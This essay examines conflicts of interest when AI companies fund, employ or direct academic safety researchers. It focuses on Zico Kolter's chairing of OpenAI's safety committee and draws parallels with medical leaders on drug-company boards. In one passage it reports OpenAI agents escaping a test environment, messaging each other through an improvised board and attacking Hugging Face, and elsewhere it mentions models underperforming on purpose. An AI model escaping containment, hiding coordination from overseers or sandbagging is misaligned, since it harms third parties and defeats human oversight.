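# Conflicts of interest in safety research shared between AI companies and academic labs

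## What a conflict of interest is, and what ties AI companies to academic safety labs

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people can misuse them and how their makers can keep them under control. Universities and small non-profit institutes do much of this research, and they do it on models owned by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. These companies also fund academic projects, lend out models and computing power, hire professors part-time, appoint them to advisory councils and boards, and write papers with them. A researcher may therefore have to report that a product is dangerous, or that a company's safety test does not measure what the company claims, while that company pays her students. People in medicine and economics have long asked whether researchers can judge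 a company's products fairly while taking its money, but the question is fairly new in AI.

### The definition

The usual definition comes from a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, who distinguished primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is what the professional's job exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a study. A secondary interest is anything else the professional may want, most obviously money, but also promotion, fame, or helping a friend. There is nothing wrong with wanting these things. A conflict of interest arises under conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgment about the primary one. The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, adopted the distinction in a 2009 report and described a conflict as circumstances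 that create a *risk* of undue influence.

Neither version requires that anyone's judgment was actually biased, because bias is hard to detect. Outsiders cannot see a researcher's motives, and the researcher cannot see them much better. A professor who softens a sentence about a sponsor usually believes that the softer sentence is more accurate. A rule that required proof of bias would hardly ever apply. Courts follow the same logic when a judge who owns shares in one of the parties has to step aside before hearing any evidence. Saying that a researcher has a conflict of interest therefore does not accuse her of bias, and she still has the conflict even if it did not influence her.

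Some AI researchers already report their interests this way. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist on which authors must list funding, free access to computing or models, present and past jobs, shares, and relatives who work for any company with a stake in language models, whether or not they believe any of it affected the research. One entry lists about $70 of model use, paid for by a Swiss public grant. Even amounts this small belong on the form. Thompson grades the seriousness of a conflict by how likely the influence is and how much harm it would do, and readers can judge either only if small and large ties appear on the same list.

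Conflicts of interest can be financial or non-financial. Rules concentrate on financial interests (grants, fees, shares) mainly because they are easier to count, but non-financial interests can be stronger. A young researcher may care more about a job offer, or about early access to a model that rival labs cannot use, than about a fee. Conflicts can also be personal, belonging to one researcher, or institutional, belonging to a university or its leaders. An institutional conflict can affect the work of a professor who has never taken money from the company, because her dean does not want to lose the company as a donor.

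There are five common responses, here from weakest to strongest.

- Disclosure means telling readers, employers or the public about the interest. It leaves the interest and its influence exactly where they were, and hands the reader the job of discounting for them.
- Outside review means that somebody without the interest checks the work. A reviewer can catch a bad analysis but not a question that nobody asked.
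- Recusal means taking no part in a decision that touches one's own interest. The person keeps the interest, and the colleagues who decide instead know perfectly well what it is.
- Divestment means giving the interest up, usually by selling shares. Friendships, loyalties and hopes of future work survive the sale.
- Prohibition bars the tie altogether. It leaves the non-financial interests, and it leaves undone whatever work needed the company's money or data.

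Real proposals combine these approaches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, combines public registers of conflicts with cooling-off periods for staff who move between an auditor and the company it audits. At the strictest end, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, borrow from medical ethics the idea of "sequestration", which means ending or severely reducing commercial relationships. They regard disclosure as little more than a notice that a problem exists.

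### Grants, fellowships, credits and access

A company grant can go straight to a laboratory or pass through an intermediary such as the Alignment Project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced models, runs this fund for outside research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, public agencies and charities. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave a new total of £27 million in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries. Individual grants go up to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The government also promised a second round.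 AISI now lists applications as closed and thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The fund's terms partly separate funders from researchers. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, and in the first round shortlisted applicants spent four weeks revising their proposals with a "research sponsor". OpenAI has said that its money does not affect which projects are chosen, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* on the news aggregator Particle.news. But for-profit applicants must accept extra terms that follow from the funding partners' requirements, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. BABL AI's *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK-Led Global Coalition to Advance AI Safety Research* also lists Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, as a member of the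 fund's expert advisory board.

Fellowships create a closer tie, because the company's own staff supervise the work. Anthropic advertised four-month fellowships for cohorts starting in May and July 2026 at $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing per fellow. Anthropic researchers mentor the fellows, whose projects have to fit the company's research priorities. Over 80% of the previous cohort produced papers. Over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time job offer, and the company lists interest in a full-time role among the signs of a good candidate. The prospect of a job is a clear secondary interest, and probably a stronger one than the stipend. The programme also recruits through universities, and the University of Chicago's graduate site has an *Anthropic Fellows Program* page that lists the same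 sums.

OpenAI has a similar pilot programme. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) offered outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for models) or a dataset, and they get no access to internal systems. The announcement gives no amounts, but Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* reports the same figures as for Anthropic's programme, $3,850 a week and $15,000 a month. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI posted the news hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing proves little about motive, since mentors and a Berkeley workspace take more than a few hours to arrange.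 But it shows how a company can use outside research to answer criticism of its internal research, whatever the quality of either.

Credits and seats are the most common tie. A credit pays for requests that other software makes to a model through its API, and a seat is a user account. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program both give credits, and Anthropic has separately announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, compared the public terms of ten academic access programmes, including both of those credit programmes, as they stood on 19 September 2026. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about use or results. Her two separate model-assisted readings of the documents agreed on these points, though they disagreed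 on several less clear-cut questions. Lavinda's concern is whether awards turn into usable tools, but for conflicts of interest the missing end date matters most. A lab that builds a year of experiments on credits that might not continue has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody there threatens anything.

Her own university's handling of an AI tool award gives a small reason to doubt institutional oversight. Its policy required review of even free AI tools, so she asked whether her team could use a 25-seat award. Eighteen days later she had received only an automated ticket. This was one request at one university, and the review concerned data and purchasing rather than conflicts of interest. Still, a university that could not tell a professor whether she may accept the tool seems unlikely to have considered how accepting it might affect her research.

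Access to models before release, or with their safeguards off, is scarcer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early versions of a model, versions with fewer safety restrictions, and in some cases the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Seeing the chain of thought lets testers look for models that underperform on purpose, which they might otherwise miss. OpenAI offers all these testers compensation, as direct payment, subsidised model use or both. It says that payment never depends on the results, and that some testers decline it. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements.

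### Papers, posts and shares

Company and university scientists often write papers together. They are tied less by payment than by a shared stake in the result and by the company's data or computing, which the academics could not supply. Joint appointments create a closer tie, because the professor then has two employers, one of which sells what she studies. Abdalla and Abdalla give the Vector Institute in Toronto as an example. Its faculty has included a vice president of Google and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia, and about a third of its money came from industry. They thought the institute was largely quiet on ethical questions about its funders, but added that the funders might not be the cause.

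Advisory posts are a weaker tie. OpenAI, for instance, consults a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. An adviser may gain influence over a product that millions use, which is a good reason to serve, but she would lose that influence if she fell out with the company.

Equity, an ownership stake, differs from all of these because its value depends on the company's success. A damaging finding may lower the value of a researcher's shares, but it does not change the value of a grant. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in frontier companies, which makes it hard to find inspectors who know the systems and own no part of the companies. A board seat makes the researcher an insider, with a legal duty to the organisation and a vote on what it does.

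### Who controls publication

A professor who tests a public model on her own grant can ordinarily publish what she likes, but early access comes with restrictions. OpenAI has released excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One allows testers to use their work for academic publication only if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information covers unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. A second, looser excerpt exempts non-commercial academic work from confidentiality if OpenAI approves it or if the results come from a publicly available version. Most confidentiality obligations in that excerpt end after two years, except those for trade secrets.

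OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it can name several critical-capability reports that came out after such review. Reviewing for confidentiality is easy to defend, but reviewing for accuracy is harder to defend because testers and developers often disagree about what is accurate, and under the first excerpt the developer makes the final decision.

It is less clear who gives final permission to publish fellowship research. OpenAI and Anthropic both want a public output, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's posting states who decides. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that scientists at technology companies generally need approval before they publish. An academic who writes a joint paper with them therefore gets their data but also becomes subject to their approval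 process. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked Google documents that told the company's scientists to "strike a positive tone".

### How common the ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* is the starting point for any count of ties between AI companies and universities. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists, and the paper compares the two industries' funding of universities. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to corrupt anyone, since they have no internal documents like those that lawsuits forced tobacco firms to release. Their numbers do not depend on the analogy. They searched websites and CVs for awards or grants from any of 14 companies, including OpenAI, to the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto.

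Of the 149 professors with enough information available, 77 (52%) had received direct company funding at some point. If past employment and graduate funding are included, the figure rises to 125 of 148 (84%). Among faculty with at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, 19 of 33 (58%) had received direct funding, and 32 of 33 had some financial tie.

These percentages leave out the many professors whose funding is unknown. The 77 known to have company money make up 29% of all 267 professors. If every unknown case also had company money, the share would be 73%, so the true figure lies somewhere between the two. The widely quotable claim about ethics researchers is also weaker than it looks, because the share with direct funding was the same among AI faculty in general, at 58% (48 of 83). On this evidence, companies funded AI faculty in general, including the ethicists in AI departments,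 and did not single out ethicists. The sample is also limited to four rich universities before May 2020, and its category, "ethics and fairness", overlaps with today's safety research but is not the same field.

There appears to be no newer public count of faculty. The most recent count of funding is by paper. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. It averaged 10% over 2018–2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers. High citation rates were reached by 12% of company-funded papers, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding.

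The 52% and one-in-ten figures measure different things. The first is the share of professors who have ever won a company award, while the second is the share of papers whose acknowledgements name a company as funder. Gnewuch and Ruas call their figure a lower bound, and there is reason to think the true share is much higher. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found over a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received funding or fellowships from the company, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. People and papers do not match one to one, but one would expect more papers than people.

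Joint authorship also rose. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the share of joint company–university papers at leading conferences was flat from 2010 to 2017 and rose from 2018 to about 2021. Google leads two of the subfields in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), with 950 collaborations for Google Research in computer vision and 348 for Google in machine learning. These figures all cover AI research as a whole, without separating out safety, and the funding data stop in 2022, before the fellowships and most of the access programmes above existed.

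### The dispute over dependence

One argument for sharing safety research is that companies own the equipment it needs. OpenAI says frontier labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires frontier models and heavy computing, and gives this as a reason to do much of that research in-house while funding other kinds elsewhere. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, and by 2024 industry produced 90% of notable models. Even Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open their systems, so academics who want to do good "must expose themselves to conflicts of interests".

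Critics worry mostly about selection, which can bias a field even if every researcher is honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this process industrial selection. Scientists honestly differ in their methods and hunches, and a company funds those whose approach suits it, then leaves them alone. The funding helps them get better data and publish more papers, which leads to promotion, and in time they review and edit the work of others. The field shifts even though no researcher has changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point to medicine, where company-funded studies of drugs and devices routinely report higher effectiveness. Technology companies have used similar reasoning against their critics. Google, for example, once cast doubt on a campaign group critical of it because the group was funded by Oracle, a rival.

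Evidence that this has happened in AI safety is thinner. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes an effect on the topics that safety researchers pursue, with company work leaning towards questions that arise before a model's release rather than harms that show up in use. Companies might have good reasons for that, since testing before release is what they are best equipped to do. The form of the support may exert a subtler pressure. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, about studies with human participants, and found that the main barrier was a lack of time, money and participants. API credits pay for running models but not for human participants, so a field that relies on credits will tend to test models on models, even if no sponsor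 has expressed a preference.

The access argument is strong, but companies' supporters sometimes use it to defend more than access. It does not by itself justify stipends, company mentors or a written veto. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, which they could use without the company's support if somebody else paid. Abdalla and Abdalla would separate access from company support by law and require companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an absolute firewall between companies and academics because collaboration also helps academic findings reach products. They would rather have journals enforce disclosure and editors ask whether a company saw the results first.

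## Zico Kolter: professor, head of OpenAI's safety committee and co-founder of a safety company

A board seat ties a researcher to a company more closely than a grant does. Zico Kolter, who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, has unusual power on OpenAI's board because he chairs the committee that can stop the company from releasing a model. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells security for AI systems.

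Kolter finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2010 and has worked at Carnegie Mellon since 2012. OpenAI (2024) announced on 8 August 2024 that he would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), shortly after he became head of his department. He became the committee's chair the following month. He was once chief data scientist at C3.ai, a software company, and is still a chief expert at Bosch, the German engineering group.

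OpenAI's announcement of his appointment described Kolter as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, and so did Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. Neither mentioned that he is also a co-founder, as he says on his own website. The omission may be innocent, since the two announcements share much of their wording and probably came from one draft. But a co-founder usually owns part of the firm, which gives him a larger financial interest than an adviser who may only charge a fee.

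### How the committee got its powers

OpenAI's board set up the SSC on 28 May 2024, shortly after Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left the company and accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The committee could originally only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it. The other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's own chief executive. Five OpenAI employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days, so Altman and his staff were reviewing their own work.

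In September 2024, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. The committee could supervise the safety evaluation of new models and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. Senior managers would brief it on the evaluations for major releases, according to The Decoder. Morris took Altman's removal as a response to worries about conflicts of interest, and it is hard to read it any other way, since a chief executive wants to launch products.

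### The agreement with California

In October 2025 the committee's powers became part of a public agreement. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that earns profits for shareholders but commits itself to a public purpose in its charter. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept special shares that let it appoint the company's directors. It also received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who look after the public's interest in charities, agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains the terms that matter most for Kolter:

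- The committee belongs to the Foundation. The company must give it, by contract, an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on safety.
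- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must serve on that board alone.

Delaware obtained nearly the same terms, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*.

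Several of the agreement's protections do not apply to Kolter. A majority of the company's directors must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, although the company's board decides who meets this test. Kolter is not a director of the company. He also does not have to attend the annual training on divided loyalties, which is only for people who sit on both boards. A general promise that OpenAI will have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies does cover him, but the agreement sets no limit on what a Foundation director may earn from OpenAI or own elsewhere.

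Kolter's position is also less secure than it looks. The agreement names him as chair only at the time the restructuring takes effect, and nothing in it stops the Foundation's board from choosing somebody else later. It preserves the committee's power to halt releases, but also provides for "material changes" to the committee's authority after notice to the attorney general, and leaves open whether the attorney general could block them. Only the chair is barred from the company's board. The other three members in November 2025 all sat on both boards, so the one member outside the company's board presumably had one vote in four.

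In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). His appointment seems to meet the condition about another Foundation-only director. But California's text specifies a "current" director, which a strict reader could take to mean someone already on the board in 2025.

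Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought the restructuring, still considered the deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also called the deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, and gave the approval rights over safety as one of the main reasons. Route Fifty reported that OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked what would keep the Foundation independent of the company. OpenAI has also not published the contract that contains the approval rights or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

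### What the committee has decided

For a long time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever used its powers. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in November 2025 because the committee's proceedings were confidential. He answered six months later, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the 12 May transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, also reported the two formal delays. Kolter added that the committee had met no pushback.

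The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings, but weak evidence of how much more. Kolter did not identify the models or the dangers, so his testimony would fit either a week's delay to finish a test or a three-month delay over a serious hazard. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

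A harder case came two months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. There had been warning signs since May, when an OpenAI team noticed that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages through an improvised board. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then crashed a server, which OpenAI patched before resuming the tests on 7 July. Not For Private Gain pieced this together from OpenAI's publications and press reports, but could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

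The committee's mandate covers the development of models as well as their release. But the interventions that Kolter described were all delays to releases, and the July attack happened while OpenAI was still training and testing the models involved. A committee that mainly reviews models shortly before launch would have looked at these too late. OpenAI's written rules may have contributed to this. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release, dates from April 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework still did not include the committee's power to require safeguards by September 2026, although OpenAI had promised an update in August.

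OpenAI's safety staff, at least, treat the committee as a place to appeal. In October 2026 three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote to the SSC and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside safety organisations. They are an interested party, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about the fear, it is a direct problem for Kolter, because a committee of part-time directors learns much of what it knows from employees willing to report it.

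### Colleagues and students at Carnegie Mellon

A head of department ordinarily has a say in hiring, promotion, teaching and pay. Suppose a junior professor in Kolter's department finds that one of OpenAI's safety tests does not measure what the company claims. If she publishes, she embarrasses a committee that her head of department chairs, and perhaps casts doubt on a release that he allowed. He may not object, and may even be pleased, but she can't be sure, and the safest choice is to work on something else. Students face a milder version of this choice. A recommendation from an OpenAI director would greatly help a student who wants a job there, and she may choose her thesis topic with that in mind.

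Disclosure cannot help much here, since everybody in the department already knows about the board seat. The natural remedy is recusal, with a dean or another professor deciding on promotions, grants and complaints that involve OpenAI. When Carnegie Mellon announced the appointment, it listed Kolter's industry posts and praised his research but mentioned no such arrangement, so a worried colleague could not have learned from the announcement whom to turn to. The omission is weak evidence that no arrangement exists, because a press release is an odd place to publish one.

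Kolter also influences academic careers beyond Pittsburgh as a member of the Alignment Project's expert advisory board. OpenAI has given an assurance about its money in that fund, but the assurance does not cover advice from Kolter, who is one of its directors.

The best reason to trust Kolter as a head of department is his own research. In 2023 his team showed that a computer can search automatically for inputs that make language models bypass their safeguards, which made the whole industry's precautions look weak. OpenAI still gave him a board seat in 2024. Someone who built part of his reputation on exposing flaws in companies' models is less likely than most to punish a colleague for doing the same.

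But he did that research as an outsider. He now attends meetings where directors may hear about weaknesses in unreleased models, and he can hardly publish what he hears there. If his group published fewer attacks on OpenAI's models than on its competitors', other researchers could not tell whether OpenAI's models were harder to attack, Kolter was keeping a confidence, or his students had preferred another target.

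### Gray Swan's customers and OpenAI's standards

Gray Swan could gain from Kolter's position if OpenAI buys from it. Any contract between the two companies would give him a financial interest in the payment, while his committee relies on safety testing to decide whether a model is ready. Boards often face this kind of conflict and usually handle it by excluding the interested director from the discussion.

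OpenAI's standards could help Gray Swan even without a contract between the two companies. The SSC can require safeguards before a release. When it asks for more automated attacks on a model or a better filter, it increases demand for security companies' products, and other developers may copy OpenAI. Around the time of his appointment, Kolter told the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* that "we're going to need more and more automated ways to assess their safety" (The Bradford Era, *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety*, 2024). He is probably right, and his research had suggested the same before he joined the board, but the argument could also help a company like Gray Swan sell its products.

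Kolter's conflict of interest is hard to correct for because his role at Gray Swan could bias him in either direction. He has a reason to go easy on OpenAI if he wants it as a customer, and a reason to be strict if he wants every developer to buy more testing. People worried about AI might welcome that strictness. He could also be strict about some dangers and relaxed about others, because a testing company can earn money from more testing for attacks but not from a six-month delay.

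The arguments for his appointment do little to answer this concern. His technical competence creates the problem, because Gray Swan and the SSC both want him for the same expertise. Keeping him off the company's board does not remove his interest in Gray Swan, and it even means the agreement's independence test does not apply to him. Some safety researchers have no company of their own, although OpenAI might have struggled to find one with his record of research on attacks.

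This is also the easiest of Kolter's conflicts to fix. He could sell any shares he holds, as his co-founder Dan Hendrycks chose to do, or take no part in decisions about security suppliers. Selling would also resolve most of the broader conflict over standards, which recusal would not, because nearly everything the committee discusses could affect the market for AI security. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so the public cannot tell whether Kolter must step aside when the committee discusses a supplier.

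Even OpenAI's critics have paid little attention to this. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six include D'Angelo, whose company is a large OpenAI customer, but not Kolter. He arguably belongs on that list because he co-founded a company that sells AI security. His post at Bosch matters less, because a single OpenAI release decision is unlikely to make much difference to an engineering group of that size.

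### A director's duties to the body he checks

Directors must be loyal to the organisation they direct, which can conflict with Kolter's task of restraining it. The restructuring handled this problem better than it handled the conflict over Gray Swan. As a Foundation director, Kolter owes his duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public that the mission should benefit, not to the company's shareholders. By contrast, all nine of the other directors whom Not For Private Gain listed in September 2026, before Christiano joined, sat on both boards.

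The separation is incomplete because the Foundation is a large shareholder. Not For Private Gain puts its stake at close to $200 billion. A delayed release that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Legally, that loss should not matter, because the charter rule in the California agreement excludes shareholders' financial interests from safety decisions, including the committee's. But the Foundation funds medical research among other things, and a director who cares about that work will know that halting a release might leave less money for it.

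Kolter depends on the company for information, which is probably a bigger problem than the money. He testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. His committee is made up of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has any staff of its own. At the same trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Kolter has the right to attend the company's board meetings, but this helps only if the board hears about a problem. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board and did not understand what it meant, so having an observer at board meetings could not have helped.

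The committee does not have to remain this dependent. The California agreement requires the company to lend the Foundation the staff, models and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Borrowed employees would be better than nobody, but they could not fully replace independent ones because they would still have careers at the company. OpenAI has not disclosed how much help the Foundation has received.

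Kolter's expertise matters most here, because a chair who has designed attacks on language models can read an evaluation and notice which test is missing. Most lawyers or generals would need to ask somebody at the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, is one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, and the company had once sent a subpoena to his home. He still told O'Brien in 2025 that Kolter "seems like a good choice", and was cautiously optimistic provided that the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin was one of the five people who signed the Not For Private Gain review, which found no such staff. He is a campaigner and may be biased, but OpenAI could show that the committee has staff by naming one employee who works for it.

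Kolter's duty of confidence also makes the committee's work harder to check. He published his scientific findings so that others could test them, but as a director he kept quiet about whether the committee had ever delayed a model until a lawsuit brought it out. He was entitled to do so, and a board that discusses unreleased models needs some secrecy. But his silence left the public to judge the committee largely by its chair's reputation. OpenAI's company is due to issue its first annual report on its mission around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked it to explain in that report when the committee delayed a model, what staff the committee has, and how OpenAI's directors handle their conflicts.

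## University leaders on the boards of drug companies

American doctors have argued since at least 2006 about university leaders who sit on company boards. A medical school dean who is also a director of a drug company has a say in the careers of researchers who may test that company's medicines. Her position is much like that of Kolter, who runs a university department while he chairs OpenAI's safety committee.

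### How many leaders, and how much money

The first of two counts by Timothy Anderson, a doctor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues appeared in *JAMA* in 2014. It covered 47 of the world's 50 largest drug companies by 2012 sales, leaving out three private ones that published nothing about their boards. Of the 47, 19 (40%) had at least one director who also held a leading post at an American academic medical centre, meaning a medical school and its hospitals. Among the 17 companies based in the United States, 16 did, according to UPMC (2014), the Pittsburgh medical centre that announced the results. The 18 people who held both roles made up about 3% of all the directors. They held 21 senior posts between them, including two university presidencies, six deanships and seven posts as head of a department or research centre. The companies paid them an average of $312,564 for the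 year.

Anderson, Good and Gellad (2015), writing in the *BMJ*, examined 442 publicly traded American health-care companies of every size, including makers of medical equipment and operators of hospitals. Of these, 180 (41%) had at least one director with an academic post. There were 279 such directors, about 8% of the total, and they came from 85 institutions, including 19 of the 20 medical schools with the most federal research money. The companies paid them a median of $193,000 a year, and their median holding was about 50,700 shares in the company.

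The two shares of about 40% measure different groups. The *JAMA* figure covers people who held leadership positions. Only 73 of the 279 directors in the *BMJ* study were leaders, while 121 were professors and 85 were trustees, who oversee a university or hospital without working there. For a head of department like Kolter, the most useful figure may come from a 2006 survey cited by Anderson, Good and Gellad, in which 11% of medical department chairs served on a company board.

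These figures are over ten years old, and there appears to be no newer count on the same scale. A smaller review, BioPharma Dive's *Memorial Sloan Kettering scandal raises questions for pharma's biggest corporate boards* (2018), found that about two-thirds of the largest drug companies had a director who was also paid to lead a nonprofit.

### Why a board seat is a stronger tie than a grant

A company pays its directors personally, usually partly in shares or options, while a company grant usually goes to the university, which spends it on staff and equipment.

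Directors also have a legal duty to look after the company's interests in general, whereas a consultant only advises on a particular question. McCoy, Gaines and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Assessing the Permissibility of Academic Leaders’ Outside Activities* that this duty remains even if the director declines all payment. Poses, Smith and colleagues, who made an earlier count from 2005 data, thought that such a duty ought to affect a leader's thinking much more than a gift or a research payment would.

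That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. The duty covers only what she does as a director, so it does not require her to favour the company when she is working as a dean. However, she still knows as dean what she learned on the board. If she hears at a board meeting that a drug is failing, she has to keep quiet while researchers at her own medical school plan two years of work on it.

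A university leader's conflict of interest differs from a professor's mainly in how many people it affects. A professor with a company grant may bias her own papers, but a dean or head of department who joins a company's board creates an institutional conflict as well as a personal one. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported at the time that Anderson and his co-authors had concluded in *JAMA* that internal disclosure was not enough to manage this conflict. They also stressed that serving on these boards was legal and might do some good.

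### Memorial Sloan Kettering

According to The Hospitalist, 12 doctors and researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a nonprofit hospital and research institute in New York, sat on the boards of publicly traded companies in September 2018, more than at any other major cancer centre. Four months later the hospital barred its top executives from such boards.

The crisis at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center began with José Baselga, its chief medical officer. ProPublica and the *New York Times* compared his journal articles with a federal database in which drug and device companies report their payments to doctors. Nine companies had paid him nearly $3.5 million between August 2013 and the end of 2017. He had disclosed no company ties in more than 100 articles, about 60% of those he had published since 2013. Baselga said the lapses were unintentional and promised to correct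 17 articles. He argued that 62 of the others described early laboratory work or similar research and needed no disclosure. This defence is weak because companies use early research to decide which drugs to develop, and in about two-thirds of the articles at least one of his co-authors had listed their own ties.

Baselga had also sat on at least six company boards since 2013. One of them, Varian, sold radiation equipment to the hospital and paid him $260,000 in 2017. He and the hospital said they had kept him out of any business between Varian and the hospital. The hospital added that he had told it about his outside work and that he was responsible for informing the journals. Doctors who read his articles did not know about the payments. He resigned within a week of the report.

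ProPublica later summarised other cases that followed. A member of the hospital's executive board, the head of its pathology department and the head of one of its laboratories had founded Paige.AI, a start-up that applies artificial intelligence to medical images. The hospital gave the company an exclusive licence to images of 25 million tissue slides collected from patients over decades. Insiders therefore stood to gain from a contract their own institution had signed, and would have even if they had disclosed their interests fully in journals. A hospital vice-president had received shares worth nearly $1.4 million for representing the hospital on the board of another start-up, Y-mAbs Therapeutics, and the hospital told him to hand them over.

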